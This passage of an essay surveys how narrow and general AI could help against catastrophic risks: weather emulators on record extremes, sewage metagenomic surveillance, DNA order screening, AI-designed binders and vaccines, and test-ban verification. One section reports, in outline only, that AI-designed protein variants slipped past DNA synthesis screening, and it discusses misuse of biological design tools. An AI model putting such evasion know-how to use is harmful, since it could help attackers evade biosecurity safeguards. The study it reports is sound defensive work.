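The largest test of unprecedented weather initially favoured physics-based models. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2020 when a point on land broke its 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Most of the emulators beat ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model across all weather, but the physics-based model forecast the records better at almost every lead time. The emulators' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were capped near the old maximum.

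In October 2026 two papers challenged this comparison. Grading forecasts only on days when a record fell has an obvious flaw, since a forecaster who predicted a record every day would look excellent. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, whose authors include the lead author of the earlier study, counted false alarms as well. Their rates for 2022 work out as follows for every 1,000 heat records:

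| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF high-resolution (physics) | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora (AI) | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 184 | 816 | 182 |

The physics-based model correctly predicted the most records but also raised by far the most false alarms. It ranked first when Biegert and colleagues scored only the days when records were broken, but last at longer lead times on a measure that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. The models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about extremes and differed mainly in how readily they predicted one. The physics-based model may be the better guide for a city deciding whether to open cooling centres, because a false alarm costs little. An evacuation is expensive, so a model with fewer false alarms might be better there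 even if it misses more extremes.

Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by also running tests that counted false alarms, and the physics-based model still performed better. But they compared it only with deterministic emulators, which predict close to an average of the possible outcomes, while the physics-based model predicts one possible outcome at full intensity.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared AI ensembles with numerical ensembles instead. DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than ECMWF's ensemble at forecasting three days ahead whether a heat record would be broken, and GenCast scored 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A routine statistical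 correction reduced ECMWF's share to a similar level, but the emulators still had better overall scores.

Even the list of records is uncertain. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in one standard reconstruction of the weather and 795,818 in another, with only 317,268 in common. The emulators clearly outperformed ECMWF's forecasts when tested against the second reconstruction, but did so less consistently against the first. They also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. Between 50% and 52% of station records exceeded all the emulators' forecasts, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF's. The study covers only one variable in one year. Messori and colleagues, who reviewed 73 published studies and excluded preprints, concluded that physics-based models still predict records better, but noted that almost all the tests used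 deterministic emulators.

The evidence on both sides mostly concerns events milder than a true surprise. A town can break its May record by a tenth of a degree on a day that would be ordinary somewhere else, and the Dubai study suggests that emulators handle such cases by using what they learned from weather in other places. The removed-cyclone experiment is better evidence about events with no precedent anywhere, because the networks differed only in their training data. Its main limitation is that it tested FourCastNet, an early, deterministic emulator. Sun and colleagues expect newer emulators to share the weakness because they learn in a similar way, but better training may have reduced it.

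### From weather to climate

Climate emulators repeat the same kind of step many more times to simulate years or decades. Their speed should let researchers simulate thousands of years and count rare disasters that a short record misses. The cyclone experiment casts doubt on this use, because if an emulator cannot produce storms stronger than those in its training data, running it for longer will not show how often they occur.

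Warming makes the problem worse by pushing the atmosphere further beyond the conditions in the archive. Short forecasts still seem fairly accurate in a warmer climate because each starts from an up-to-date analysis, but a simulation of the next century gets no such correction. Developers could train emulators on physics-based simulations of warmer climates, but Messori and colleagues describe this approach as largely untested for record-breaking weather.

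The climate changes most relevant to human survival are even further from the data. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system shifts to a new state. For example, the Atlantic currents that warm northern Europe might collapse. No such collapse has happened since 1979, so an emulator trained only on observations has no example to learn from. Messori and a colleague showed this difficulty in 2019 with a chaotic system of just three equations. A neural network reproduced the system's behaviour almost perfectly when trained on all of it, but did very badly on any part left out of the training data.

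A nuclear war could send smoke from burning cities into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. Researchers can add smoke to a physics-based model and calculate how much sunlight it absorbs. WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts 84 weather variables, but smoke is not one of them. A climate emulator could be trained on physics-based simulations of nuclear winters and then run many variations with little computation, but it would reproduce any mistakes in those simulations. It also could not estimate how much smoke the fires would produce, which is one of the largest uncertainties.

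### Warning and prevention

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted roughly 38 million farmers monsoon forecasts based partly on AIFS and another AI model. According to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), both models predicted that the rains would arrive early in the south and then stall for almost three weeks. Farmers could use this forecast to delay planting, though it couldn't prevent the stall.

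The Dubai flood shows that a good forecast can achieve little by itself. ECMWF's physics-based model also predicted the storm quite accurately, so the warning did not depend on AI. The flood still killed five people and caused about $3 billion in insured losses, because the city was not built for that much rain. Larger drains would have helped more than a better emulator. Likewise, the danger from climate change depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit and how well they adapt. An AI system might design cheaper batteries or stronger sea walls, but governments and companies would still have to pay for them and build them.

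### Repairing the failure on unseen events

Meteorologists already have physics-based models that can handle storms missing from the archive, because the equations of motion apply to a Category 5 cyclone whether or not anyone has recorded one. These models have errors of their own, and combining them with emulators often works better than using them alone. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, researchers fed the large-scale winds from an emulator into a detailed physics-based model of the region. This gave useful forecasts of extreme rainfall up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when the large-scale winds came from a physics-based model.

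Physics-based models can also supply the missing examples. A program runs many simulations, drops those heading towards ordinary weather and makes more copies of those heading towards an extreme. An emulator can quickly guess which simulations to drop and which to copy, an approach that *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) develops. The extreme storms then go into the emulator's training data. Hakim and Agrawal used a related method in *Gray Swan Factory* (2026), making small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The altered storm turned west towards the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. Researchers still have to check that such storms are physically realistic before training an emulator on them.

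A general AI might recognise that a hurricane was entering conditions outside the emulator's training data, because it could use physics to reason about the storm. But it would probably have to run a physics-based model to estimate the wind speeds, and forecasters already do that. A narrow program would provide much of the same benefit by raising an alarm whenever conditions differed too much from the training data. Greater autonomy would add even less, since forecasters usually have hours or days to decide whether to issue a warning.

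The more immediate danger is that weather agencies will give up their physics-based models to save money. Zhang and colleagues urge governments to keep funding both physics-based models and emulators, and to run them in parallel. Without the physics-based models, agencies would lose an independent check on the emulators. They would also lose the main source of the analyses that most emulators use for training and as the starting point for their forecasts.

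## Detecting new pathogens

Engineered pandemics are among the largest hazards in Ord's table, and defending against one starts with noticing the outbreak. Early in an epidemic, infections can double every week or so, and health officials who learn of a new disease at a hundred cases have options they would no longer have at ten thousand.

Most tests can't find a pathogen that nobody is looking for. The standard method, the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), copies one chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. It is cheap and sensitive, and health agencies use it routinely to monitor influenza and SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid, in sewage. But somebody has to choose the stretch in advance, so an unfamiliar virus produces no result. PCR can even miss its own target. In 2020, as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio's *Metagenomics* recounts, a small deletion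 in the SARS-CoV-2 genome stopped part of a common test from working.

Metagenomic sequencing avoids the choice, because the laboratory reads everything first and works out afterwards what was there.

### From sewage to suspicious sequences

Sewage is the usual starting point because it contains material from nearly everyone in a city, including people who never see a doctor. Technicians extract the DNA and RNA, convert the RNA into DNA, and load all the DNA into a machine that reads hundreds of millions of fragments. Each "read" is perhaps 100 to 300 genetic letters long, while the SARS-CoV-2 genome has about 30,000. Software then compares the reads with known genomes.

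In *METAGENE-1* (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025), 55% of the reads from California and Missouri sewage matched bacteria, 2% matched humans and other complex organisms, 2% matched viruses, and 41% matched nothing. Removing everything known would therefore leave about 400 million unexplained reads in every billion, presumably nearly all from harmless, uncatalogued microbes.

One way to search the remainder is to look for growth. A new pathogen's share of the reads should rise exponentially as it spreads, even if its sequence resembles nothing in a database. SecureBio's sequencing team, then called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, tried this on 84 billion pairs of reads from one city. *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) reports that the software found growing organisms, but so many short sequences were growing exponentially that the team could not piece them together at scale. The team turned to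 methods it could use sooner.

Another way is to look for signs of engineering. If someone has inserted foreign genetic material into a virus, a read that crosses the join will match one genome at one end and a different genome at the other. By July 2025 the team had searched 892 billion read pairs for such joins, and the software had flagged 413 groups of overlapping reads. That is about one flag for every two billion read pairs, few enough for people to check by hand. Most were false alarms, and 43 were engineered but harmless, mainly laboratory viruses that had contaminated the samples.

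Liu and colleagues trained a model, METAGENE-1, on genetic sequences from sewage. It has 7 billion parameters and the same architecture as Llama 2, a general language model, but it learned from 1.5 trillion letters of genetic code instead of text. During training, it predicted the next few letters of a sequence from the ones before. It should therefore assign a low probability to sequences unlike those normally found in sewage.

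METAGENE-1 outperformed earlier genetic models at distinguishing human pathogens from other sequences. It also achieved the best scores yet on standard tests designed for models trained on human and animal genomes, and did well at identifying sequences from outside its training distribution. Real sewage is a harder test because dangerous sequences are rare. If a model wrongly flagged only one harmless read in 100,000, a sample of a billion reads would produce 10,000 false alarms. METAGENE-1 is large but still narrow AI, since it handles only genetic sequences.

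### How many reads it takes

A rare virus contributes very few sequencing reads, and this largely determines the cost of early detection. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for virus detection and monitoring* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) combined sequencing data from four earlier studies with estimates of how many local people had each of 11 viruses, then calculated the share of reads each virus would make up in a week when 1% of the population caught it.

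Suppose the alarm goes off after 100 reads from the new virus. Each week, the virus's share of the reads is proportional to the number of new infections. Added up over the whole outbreak, the virus reads collected by the time 1% of people have caught it therefore equal the number from a single week in which 1% caught it. The laboratory needs

N = K / s

where N is the total number of reads it must sequence each week, K is the number of virus reads that triggers the alarm, and s is the virus's share of reads at 1% weekly infection. For SARS-CoV-2 in southern California, s was about 59 in a billion. Dividing 100 by that share gives 1.7 billion reads a week.

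The answer depends heavily on where the sewage comes from and who processes it. These are the estimates for detecting a virus like SARS-CoV-2 at a single site:

| Source of the data | Weekly reads to detect at 1% infected | Yearly cost at 1% | Yearly cost at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California | 430 million | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Southern California | 1.7 billion | $271,000 | $6.89 million |
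| Ohio | 260 billion | $11.8 million | More than $1 billion |

In a city of a million people, detection thresholds of 1% and 0.01% correspond to 10,000 and 100 infections. If infections double weekly, the more sensitive system raises the alarm six to seven weeks sooner, but in California it costs 14 to 25 times as much.

The 600-fold gap between northern California and Ohio remained after Grimm and colleagues adjusted for infection rates. They attribute such gaps largely to differences in sewers, sampling and laboratory methods, so improving those may help more than improving the software. The type of virus also matters. Norovirus, which spreads through faeces, would cost at most $141,000 a year to detect at 1% in any of the three datasets.

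Laboratories can cut the cost by using a capture panel, a set of molecular probes that pull out the genetic material of chosen viruses before sequencing. With a panel that included probes for SARS-CoV-2, the yearly cost of detection at 0.01% fell to $69,100 in northern California and $287,000 in southern California. But the probes work only on viruses similar to the chosen ones, and they may make an unexpected pathogen harder to detect.

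### What the networks have found

The largest public collection of untargeted sewage sequences comes from CASPER, a network of US laboratories that includes SecureBio. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites, with about a billion read pairs each. One such sample a week would be enough to detect a SARS-CoV-2-like virus at 1% according to the northern California estimate, but not according to the southern one. Sequencing a sample of that size costs about $900 at the $3 per billion letters that the Nucleic Acid Observatory reported paying.

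CASPER has picked up some very rare infections. In March 2026, SecureBio (2026) reported 21 detections of measles, the first from a single case in an area of more than a million people. SecureBio cautioned that nobody had yet worked out how many cases the network had missed. CASPER also found mumps downstream of an international airport. The sequence exactly matched a vaccine strain that American doctors don't use, so it probably came from a traveller recently vaccinated abroad.

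During the 2026 football World Cup, the company Biobot and two laboratories at Baylor College of Medicine monitored sewage at 14 sites serving about 14 million people. They used a capture panel for more than 3,000 viruses, so their search was broad but still targeted. Matus and Harrison (2026) report in *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* that the monitoring found 133 viral species relevant to human health, including measles in places with no reported cases. It found no Ebola, although one of the largest outbreaks on record was under way in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The Baylor laboratories had earlier used the same method to find H5N1 bird flu in the sewage of ten Texan cities.

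These cases are good evidence that sequencing can find a rare virus in real sewage, but none of them involved a new pathogen. A virus that matches no known genome is harder to detect, and the evidence on detecting one still comes mostly from trials and simulations.

Sewage is also a poor sample for some infections. The Nucleic Acid Observatory found common cold viruses harder to detect in sewage than SARS-CoV-2, which is worrying if the next pandemic virus behaves like a cold. SecureBio therefore pays field workers to collect nasal swabs from volunteers around Boston. By March 2026 they had collected more than 16,000 swabs, and the sequences from them included four strains of coronavirus other than SARS-CoV-2.

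### Coverage and delay

CASPER's sites serve 13 million people, about 4% of the US population. A virus that starts elsewhere has to reach one of those places before the network can detect it. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes a national system costing up to $100 million a year. At the Californian prices above, that would pay for roughly 14 to 50 sites able to detect a SARS-CoV-2-like virus at 0.01%. Britain is starting smaller, with a £3 million expansion of the English sewage programme described in UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026).

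Time is the other constraint. In August 2026 SecureBio said it usually took fourteen days to get a usable result after collecting a sample, though CASPER had once done it in seven. If infections double weekly, an outbreak quadruples during a fourteen-day delay but grows by about a third during a three-day delay. SecureBio has a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to cut the delay to three days. It expects most of the gain to come from faster transport, automated sample preparation and better-organised data processing, with little new research. Its laboratory can already handle more than 80 samples a week but processes far fewer because consumables are expensive.

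A more intelligent system might plan the courier routes better or design a cheaper sequencing chemistry. Cheaper sequencing would be valuable, but governments could buy much more coverage today with existing machines.

### Judging an alarm

In 2025 a contractor sequencing sewage from US cities reported finding fragments of the SARS-CoV-2 spike gene and apparently synthetic material, and said it could not rule out something malicious. The report reached public health leaders just before a holiday weekend. It was full of jargon and did not explain how the contractor had collected the sample. Experts took several days to establish that the material was contamination from the sequencing process.

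The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) uses this case to argue that officials lack an agreed way to decide whether to worry and what to do. The right response depends on context. Anthrax in the sewage of Uvalde, Texas, is unsurprising because the bacterium lives in the soil there, while a detection of Nipah virus in Nashville would probably be a laboratory error. After H5N1 spread among dairy cows in 2024, investigators traced several alarming sewage results to milk processing plants and farm vehicles.

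General-purpose models help most with reviewing flagged reads. SecureBio now gives these reads to frontier language models, along with notes on each sequence, a tool for searching genetic databases and written criteria for judging the results. The models handle the clear-cut cases, which has reduced the work for human reviewers by about 80%. A team relying on the models would also want to know how often they dismiss something that an expert would have kept.

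Broad capabilities can also be useful in harder cases. During the World Cup, Biobot repeatedly found rubella at a single site. The amount stayed flat, unlike in an outbreak, and the sequence matched a strain used in vaccines or laboratory work. A quick online search then turned up a facility in the area that makes rubella products. A language model with web access could have searched for such a facility, which a sequence classifier could not. But Biobot still lacked a validated PCR test for rubella in sewage to confirm the explanation, and the model could not have supplied one.

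Giving an AI more autonomy would save little time, because Biobot told its partners about worrying results in under 12 hours on average, while sampling and sequencing take days. An AI with authority to close an airport could also have acted on the contractor's contaminated sample before anyone checked it. Matus and Harrison say health departments' response was the part of the system they had most underestimated. Officials wanted to know how far to trust a faint signal and how to explain the uncertainty to the public. A model can help draft those answers, but somebody still needs the authority, and preferably the duty, to act on them.

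### Screening DNA orders

Surveillance starts only after people are infected. Companies that manufacture DNA can intervene earlier by checking customers' orders. Their software compares each order with databases of known sequences. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that the software flags an order if the closest match is a "sequence of concern", such as a gene from a dangerous virus or a toxin gene. Like a PCR test, this works best on threats that somebody has already listed.

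AI protein design weakens screening because it can produce a protein whose sequence differs greatly from a natural one but which may have the same function. Researchers at Microsoft and several partners tested existing screening tools against such proteins on computers. Their study in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), found that thousands of the variants went undetected. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues write in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a report on the same project, that some tools performed much less reliably than others.

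The researchers worked with the tools' developers on patches that updated the threat databases and adjusted the software. The patched tools caught an average of 97% of the variants that computer models rated most likely to work. GlobalSpec notes that nobody knows how these proteins would behave in reality, so the test cannot show how many of the missed 3% would have been dangerous.

People fixed this failure by improving narrow software, but they may have to keep fixing it. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which presents a free screening system, expects screening to block access to credible pandemic agents for many years, while protein design gradually makes it less effective. One proposed solution is to predict what an ordered sequence would do, even if it doesn't resemble any known sequence. This is much harder than matching sequences, but it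 still lies within one domain, and the advances in protein modelling that create the threat should also help to solve it. Even a perfect tool would catch only the dangerous orders that companies run through it, and Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) describes most screening as voluntary and uneven.

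## Designing vaccines and antibodies

After identifying a new virus, health officials need vaccines to prevent infection and medicines for people already infected. An antibody is a protein that sticks to one spot on a virus. If it covers the part that the virus uses to enter cells, it can block infection. A vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless piece of the virus, called an antigen, so that the body makes its own antibodies.

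### What the specialised models do

Later versions of AlphaFold predict how two proteins fit together as well as the shape of each one, so a researcher can check on a computer whether an antibody is likely to bind to a virus, and where.

EVEscape, which Nicole Thadani, Debora Marks and colleagues introduced in *Nature* in 2023, forecasts which mutations will help a virus evade existing antibodies. It scores each mutation by combining three estimates:

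P(escape) = P(virus still works) × P(antibodies can reach the site) × P(mutation disrupts binding)

The first estimate comes from a neural network trained on the sequences of related viruses, and the other two come from the protein's structure and chemistry. Using only sequences from before 2020, EVEscape predicted the later mutations of SARS-CoV-2 about as well as large laboratory experiments did.

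Protein-design models start with the target. A model such as RFdiffusion generates a backbone that would fit against the chosen part of the target. A second model, such as ProteinMPNN, picks a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that should fold into that backbone. A structure predictor then checks independently how the new protein and the target would fit together, and designers discard the candidates that fit badly. A laboratory makes the remaining proteins and tests whether they bind to the target.

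The hit rate is the share of tested designs that bind to their target. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, notes that early projects screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders, while recent ones need only tens or hundreds. The highest rates are for small, simple proteins. *ProteoCraft* (2026) reports that 29 designs, or 82.9% of those tested, bound to PD-L1, a common target for cancer drugs. *SeedProteo* (2025), from ByteDance, reports hit rates of 70% to 80% on two targets.

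Antibodies are harder to design because they bind with flexible loops. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* introduces Chai-2, a model with a 16% hit rate for entirely new antibodies, which it describes as more than 100 times better than earlier computational methods. Nanobodies, which are smaller, simpler antibody fragments, are somewhat easier. *BoltzGen* reports strong binders for two-thirds of the new targets tried, using at most 15 designs per target. These rates depend heavily on the target, so a high rate on one protein is weak evidence that a method will work on a new virus.

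### Agents that run the tools

In the Virtual Lab study, published in *Nature* in July 2025, Kyle Swanson, James Zou, John Pak and colleagues asked whether general-purpose models could plan such a project. A researcher gave one language-model agent the role of principal investigator and asked it to find proteins that bind to new variants of SARS-CoV-2. That agent created three more, an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist, and another agent criticised their work. The agents chose nanobodies over antibodies because nanobodies are smaller and therefore easier to model.

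The agents also chose to modify four known nanobodies instead of designing new ones from scratch. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* that the agents used three existing programs. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, estimated which mutations were plausible. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each altered nanobody would fit against the virus, and Rosetta estimated how strongly it would bind. The agents combined the scores, kept the best candidates and mutated them again.

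The final set contained 92 nanobodies. More than 90% were soluble when the laboratory produced them in bacteria, but only two gained the ability to bind to recent variants. One bound to JN.1 and KP.3, and the other to JN.1. The success rate for binding to recent variants was therefore about 2%, although the other hit rates come from different tasks. The experiments didn't establish whether either nanobody stops the virus from infecting cells.

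People wrote only about 1% of the words in the agents' discussions, according to CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*. This figure understates their contribution, because they also posed the question, offered guidance at key moments and did all the laboratory work. Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) reports that people also supplied software that the agents requested. Kim and colleagues add that the quality of the agents' work depended heavily on how people framed each meeting's agenda.

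The language models in the Virtual Lab therefore directed the narrow tools rather than replacing them. Later projects have mostly kept this arrangement, with agents that need much less help. *Latent-Y* (2026) describes an agent that reads the literature, picks a binding site and generates candidates with a specialised model, Latent-X2. The agent produced working nanobodies for six of nine targets, but not for the SARS-CoV-2 spike. Latent Labs, which built the agent, says it cut about two weeks of expert work to five hours, but the two-week figure is an estimate from ten protein designers.

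Shanehsazzadeh, at the AI company Anthropic, ran the largest test so far. He wrote a protocol of about 16,000 words, chose the targets and paid for computing time. Two versions of Anthropic's model Claude did the rest of the design work in sessions of 24 to 48 hours. They installed free specialist programs, decided where on each target to bind, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, and Claude found at least one binder for 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) puts the field's typical success rate at 10% to 15%.

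One target was a surface protein of Nipah virus, a dangerous pathogen that spreads from bats. Nineteen of Claude's 90 designs bound to it, compared with 69 of 666 entries in an open competition, although the best competition entries bound more tightly. Results on other targets ranged from 72 successes in 90 to none in 90, and the computer scores were little help in predicting the failures. The test shows that a general-purpose model can take over the weeks of work that experts spend operating narrow tools. It does not show whether Claude is better than human experts, because Shanehsazzadeh did not run a matching project with them.

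General models may be able to do without narrow design tools. In *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?*, Alpman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) gave language models some antibody sequences with their scores and asked for better ones. Without any specialist software, the models did about as well as a more elaborate system of agents, some of which followed expert instructions, and that system roughly matched an established narrow optimiser. However, the experiment took place entirely on a computer, and the scores came from a specialised model.

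*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for generality. The team, at Google, had language-model agents design aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind to proteins, over three rounds of laboratory tests. Existing software was little help, since ten of the 12 computer measures the team checked predicted binding about as well as chance or worse. The agents still raised their hit rate on one protein from zero to 42%. On a second protein, many of their designs began sticking to other proteins as well. The agents worked out from the laboratory data that one type of folded DNA was responsible and switched to other types, which raised the share of binders that were specific to the target from 19% to 72%.

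A narrow predictor could not have diagnosed that problem, so breadth is valuable when a project goes wrong in a field with little data. But the agents needed new measurements in every round. A round takes about ten days with DNA. Cutts and colleagues estimate three to six weeks with proteins, because a laboratory must insert each gene into cells, grow the cells and purify the protein.

### From a sequence to a vaccine

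Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows that design can be a small part of the time needed to respond to a pandemic. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the vaccine's sequence two days later. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 11 months after that.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
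|---|---|---|
| Choosing the vaccine's sequence | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making and checking the first doses | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early trials and preparing the large one | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to its main results | 27 July–30 November | 126 |
| FDA review | 30 November–18 December | 18 |
| Total | | 342 |

An AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two days, or 0.6% of the total. This slightly understates the value of design, because the two-day design relied on years of earlier work. Researchers studying related coronaviruses had already found two mutations that hold the spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine. Designing a vaccine against a virus from an unfamiliar family could take much longer, and scientists still have no HIV vaccine after four decades of trying. A better designer might make a decisive difference in such cases.

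Better design can also save time if the work happens before an outbreak. The University of Cambridge and its spin-out company DIOSynVax used machine learning to design an antigen with features common to the whole group of coronaviruses that includes SARS-CoV-2. University of Southampton's *Southampton helps trial new universal vaccine technology* (2026) describes the result as the first vaccine with an active component derived entirely from computer simulations to be tested in people. Politis reports in *AI-Designed Vaccine Tested in Humans for the First Time* that the trial had 39 volunteers and found no significant side effects. However, if none of *n* people has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 1 in 13 in this trial. Researchers can run larger trials now, without the time pressure of an outbreak.

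The 100 Days Mission takes the same approach. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, and the British government promoted it in 2021. It aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. That is 242 days faster than Moderna's schedule, and faster design can save only two of those days. The plan is to save most of the rest by preparing prototype vaccines for whole virus families, keeping trial networks and factories ready, and agreeing with regulators beforehand on what evidence they will accept.

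### Could a more capable AI shorten the trials?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the best-known reply in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that would plan and direct experiments rather than only analyse data. He argues that many trials are slow because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. A drug with a large, obvious effect gets through trials faster, and he thinks regulators could have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months. AI might also produce simulations or laboratory models that predict human reactions well enough to reduce the number of trials.

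He is right that a better vaccine needs less evidence of efficacy. The FDA wanted COVID-19 trials to rule out an efficacy below 30%. Suppose half the volunteers get a vaccine and half get a placebo. If the true efficacy were 30%, each infection would have a 59% chance (1/1.7) of occurring in the placebo group. The chance that the first seven infections would all occur there is about 2.5% (0.59⁷). A perfect vaccine could therefore pass this test after seven infections. Moderna's main analysis used 196 infections, 11 of them in vaccinated people.

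Even if a vaccine is perfect, its trial can't finish until those seven infections occur. If one unvaccinated person in 1,000 catches the virus each month, a placebo group of 15,000 will have seven cases in about two weeks. If only one in 100,000 does, the trial will take nearly four years. Infections are rarest at the start of an outbreak, when a vaccine could do the most good. Researchers could avoid the wait by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, but few people would accept that for a virus that might kill most of them.

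Testing safety also takes time. Moderna's volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and the FDA asked for half of them to be followed for at least two months after the second dose. Even if everyone had joined on the first day, the large trial would have taken about 88 days, leaving 12 of the 100 for everything else. Detecting rare side effects also requires many people. By the 3/*n* rule, if none of the 15,000 vaccinated people in a trial has a particular side effect, the trial can rule out only rates above 1 in 5,000. Ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 vaccinated people.

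An AI that could reliably predict side effects from a vaccine's molecular structure would reduce the burden of testing, but regulators would first have to check its predictions against many real trials. Regulators could also accept weaker evidence if a virus were deadly enough, which would save the same amount of time whether people or a superintelligence designed the vaccine.

Manufacturing has similar limits. Moderna finished its first batch for trials 25 days after choosing the sequence, but the vials still had to pass quality checks. The standard sterility test takes 14 days because technicians must wait to see whether any microbes grow. A more capable AI might find a faster test or a production process with a higher yield, but it could not produce billions of doses without factories and raw materials, which governments can arrange in advance.

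The 133 days between the first injection and the large trial probably offer the most room for improvement. General-purpose models could help draft trial plans, find volunteers and prepare documents for regulators, while people approved each step. Anthropic says that many parts of speeding up drug development depend more on policy and operations than on scientific capability.

Amodei's argument is stronger over a decade than during a single outbreak. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, which could include developing drugs against whole families of viruses before they are needed. If he is right, waiting for people with narrower tools to make the same discoveries would leave the world less protected in the meantime. But even these drugs would still have to be tested in trials and manufactured.

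### Narrow AI can be dangerous too

Keeping biological AI narrow makes it less likely to escape human control, but people can still misuse it. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert would not need AGI to develop a new bioweapon, only a model with strong biological capabilities. The short opinion piece cites no case of this happening, but its reasoning is sound, because the danger depends on how capable a system is in biology, and a system can be very good at biology while being useless at everything else.

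In 2023 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink distinguished two ways AI could add to the danger. General language models could give more people access to existing knowledge, while specialised biological models could make the worst attacks by skilled groups more harmful. Agents that operate design tools may do both. Shanehsazzadeh says his published protocol should let laboratories without expertise in computational protein design run their own projects. That would be good for medicine, but it would also make the need for expertise less of a barrier to misuse.

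Anthropic acknowledges this and, as of August 2026, did not let general users of its most capable public model use it for protein design. The restriction cannot cover the narrow design models that Claude used, because they were all open-source. BoltzGen's developers, for example, released the trained model and its training code. An expert can download such tools and run them without any general-purpose model.

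Some regulators have recognised that narrow models need separate treatment. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A computer design is still far from a weapon, because an attacker needs laboratory skill to make the organism and get it to work. But vaccine makers must also spend months on trials to show regulators that their product is safe, and attackers don't, so an equal improvement in design tools could help attackers more. Controls work best where a design becomes physical, for instance when companies screen DNA orders. Developers can also limit the most capable tools to verified users and leave data on dangerous viruses out of training sets, though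 leaving it out may make a model less useful for designing vaccines against those viruses.

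## Verifying arms-control agreements

Governments can also agree not to build or test a weapon. Each government then needs to check that the others are complying, which takes four steps. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, provides an example of each step.

| Step | Example from the test ban | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting signals | Seismometers record ground motion | Equipment and access |
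| Detecting a possible violation | Software and analysts pick out events | Pattern recognition |
| Attributing it | Experts judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion, and whose | Pattern recognition and physical evidence |
| Calling a breach | Governments decide whether to accuse another government | Political judgement |

Narrow AI is already good at the second step. The third often needs evidence that nobody has collected, and the fourth remains political even when every government has the same data.

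### Finding explosions among earthquakes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force, but the organisation preparing to verify it, the CTBTO in Vienna, already runs a worldwide monitoring network. Software at its data centre flags each moment when the ground motion at a station rises well above the background noise. A second program works out which flags from different stations belong to the same event, and where and when it happened. Analysts then review the list of events, delete false ones and add missing ones.

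For years the second program was Global Association, which tries combinations of detections at every point on a grid covering the Earth. It then sorts out the overlaps using many settings that engineers have to tune by hand. In 2009 machine-learning researchers began work on an alternative called NET-VISA, which searches for the set of events that best explains all the detections. For each candidate event, it compares the chance of seeing the evidence if the event happened with the chance if the detections were unrelated noise. This is an application of Bayes' rule:

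odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if real) / P(evidence if not real)

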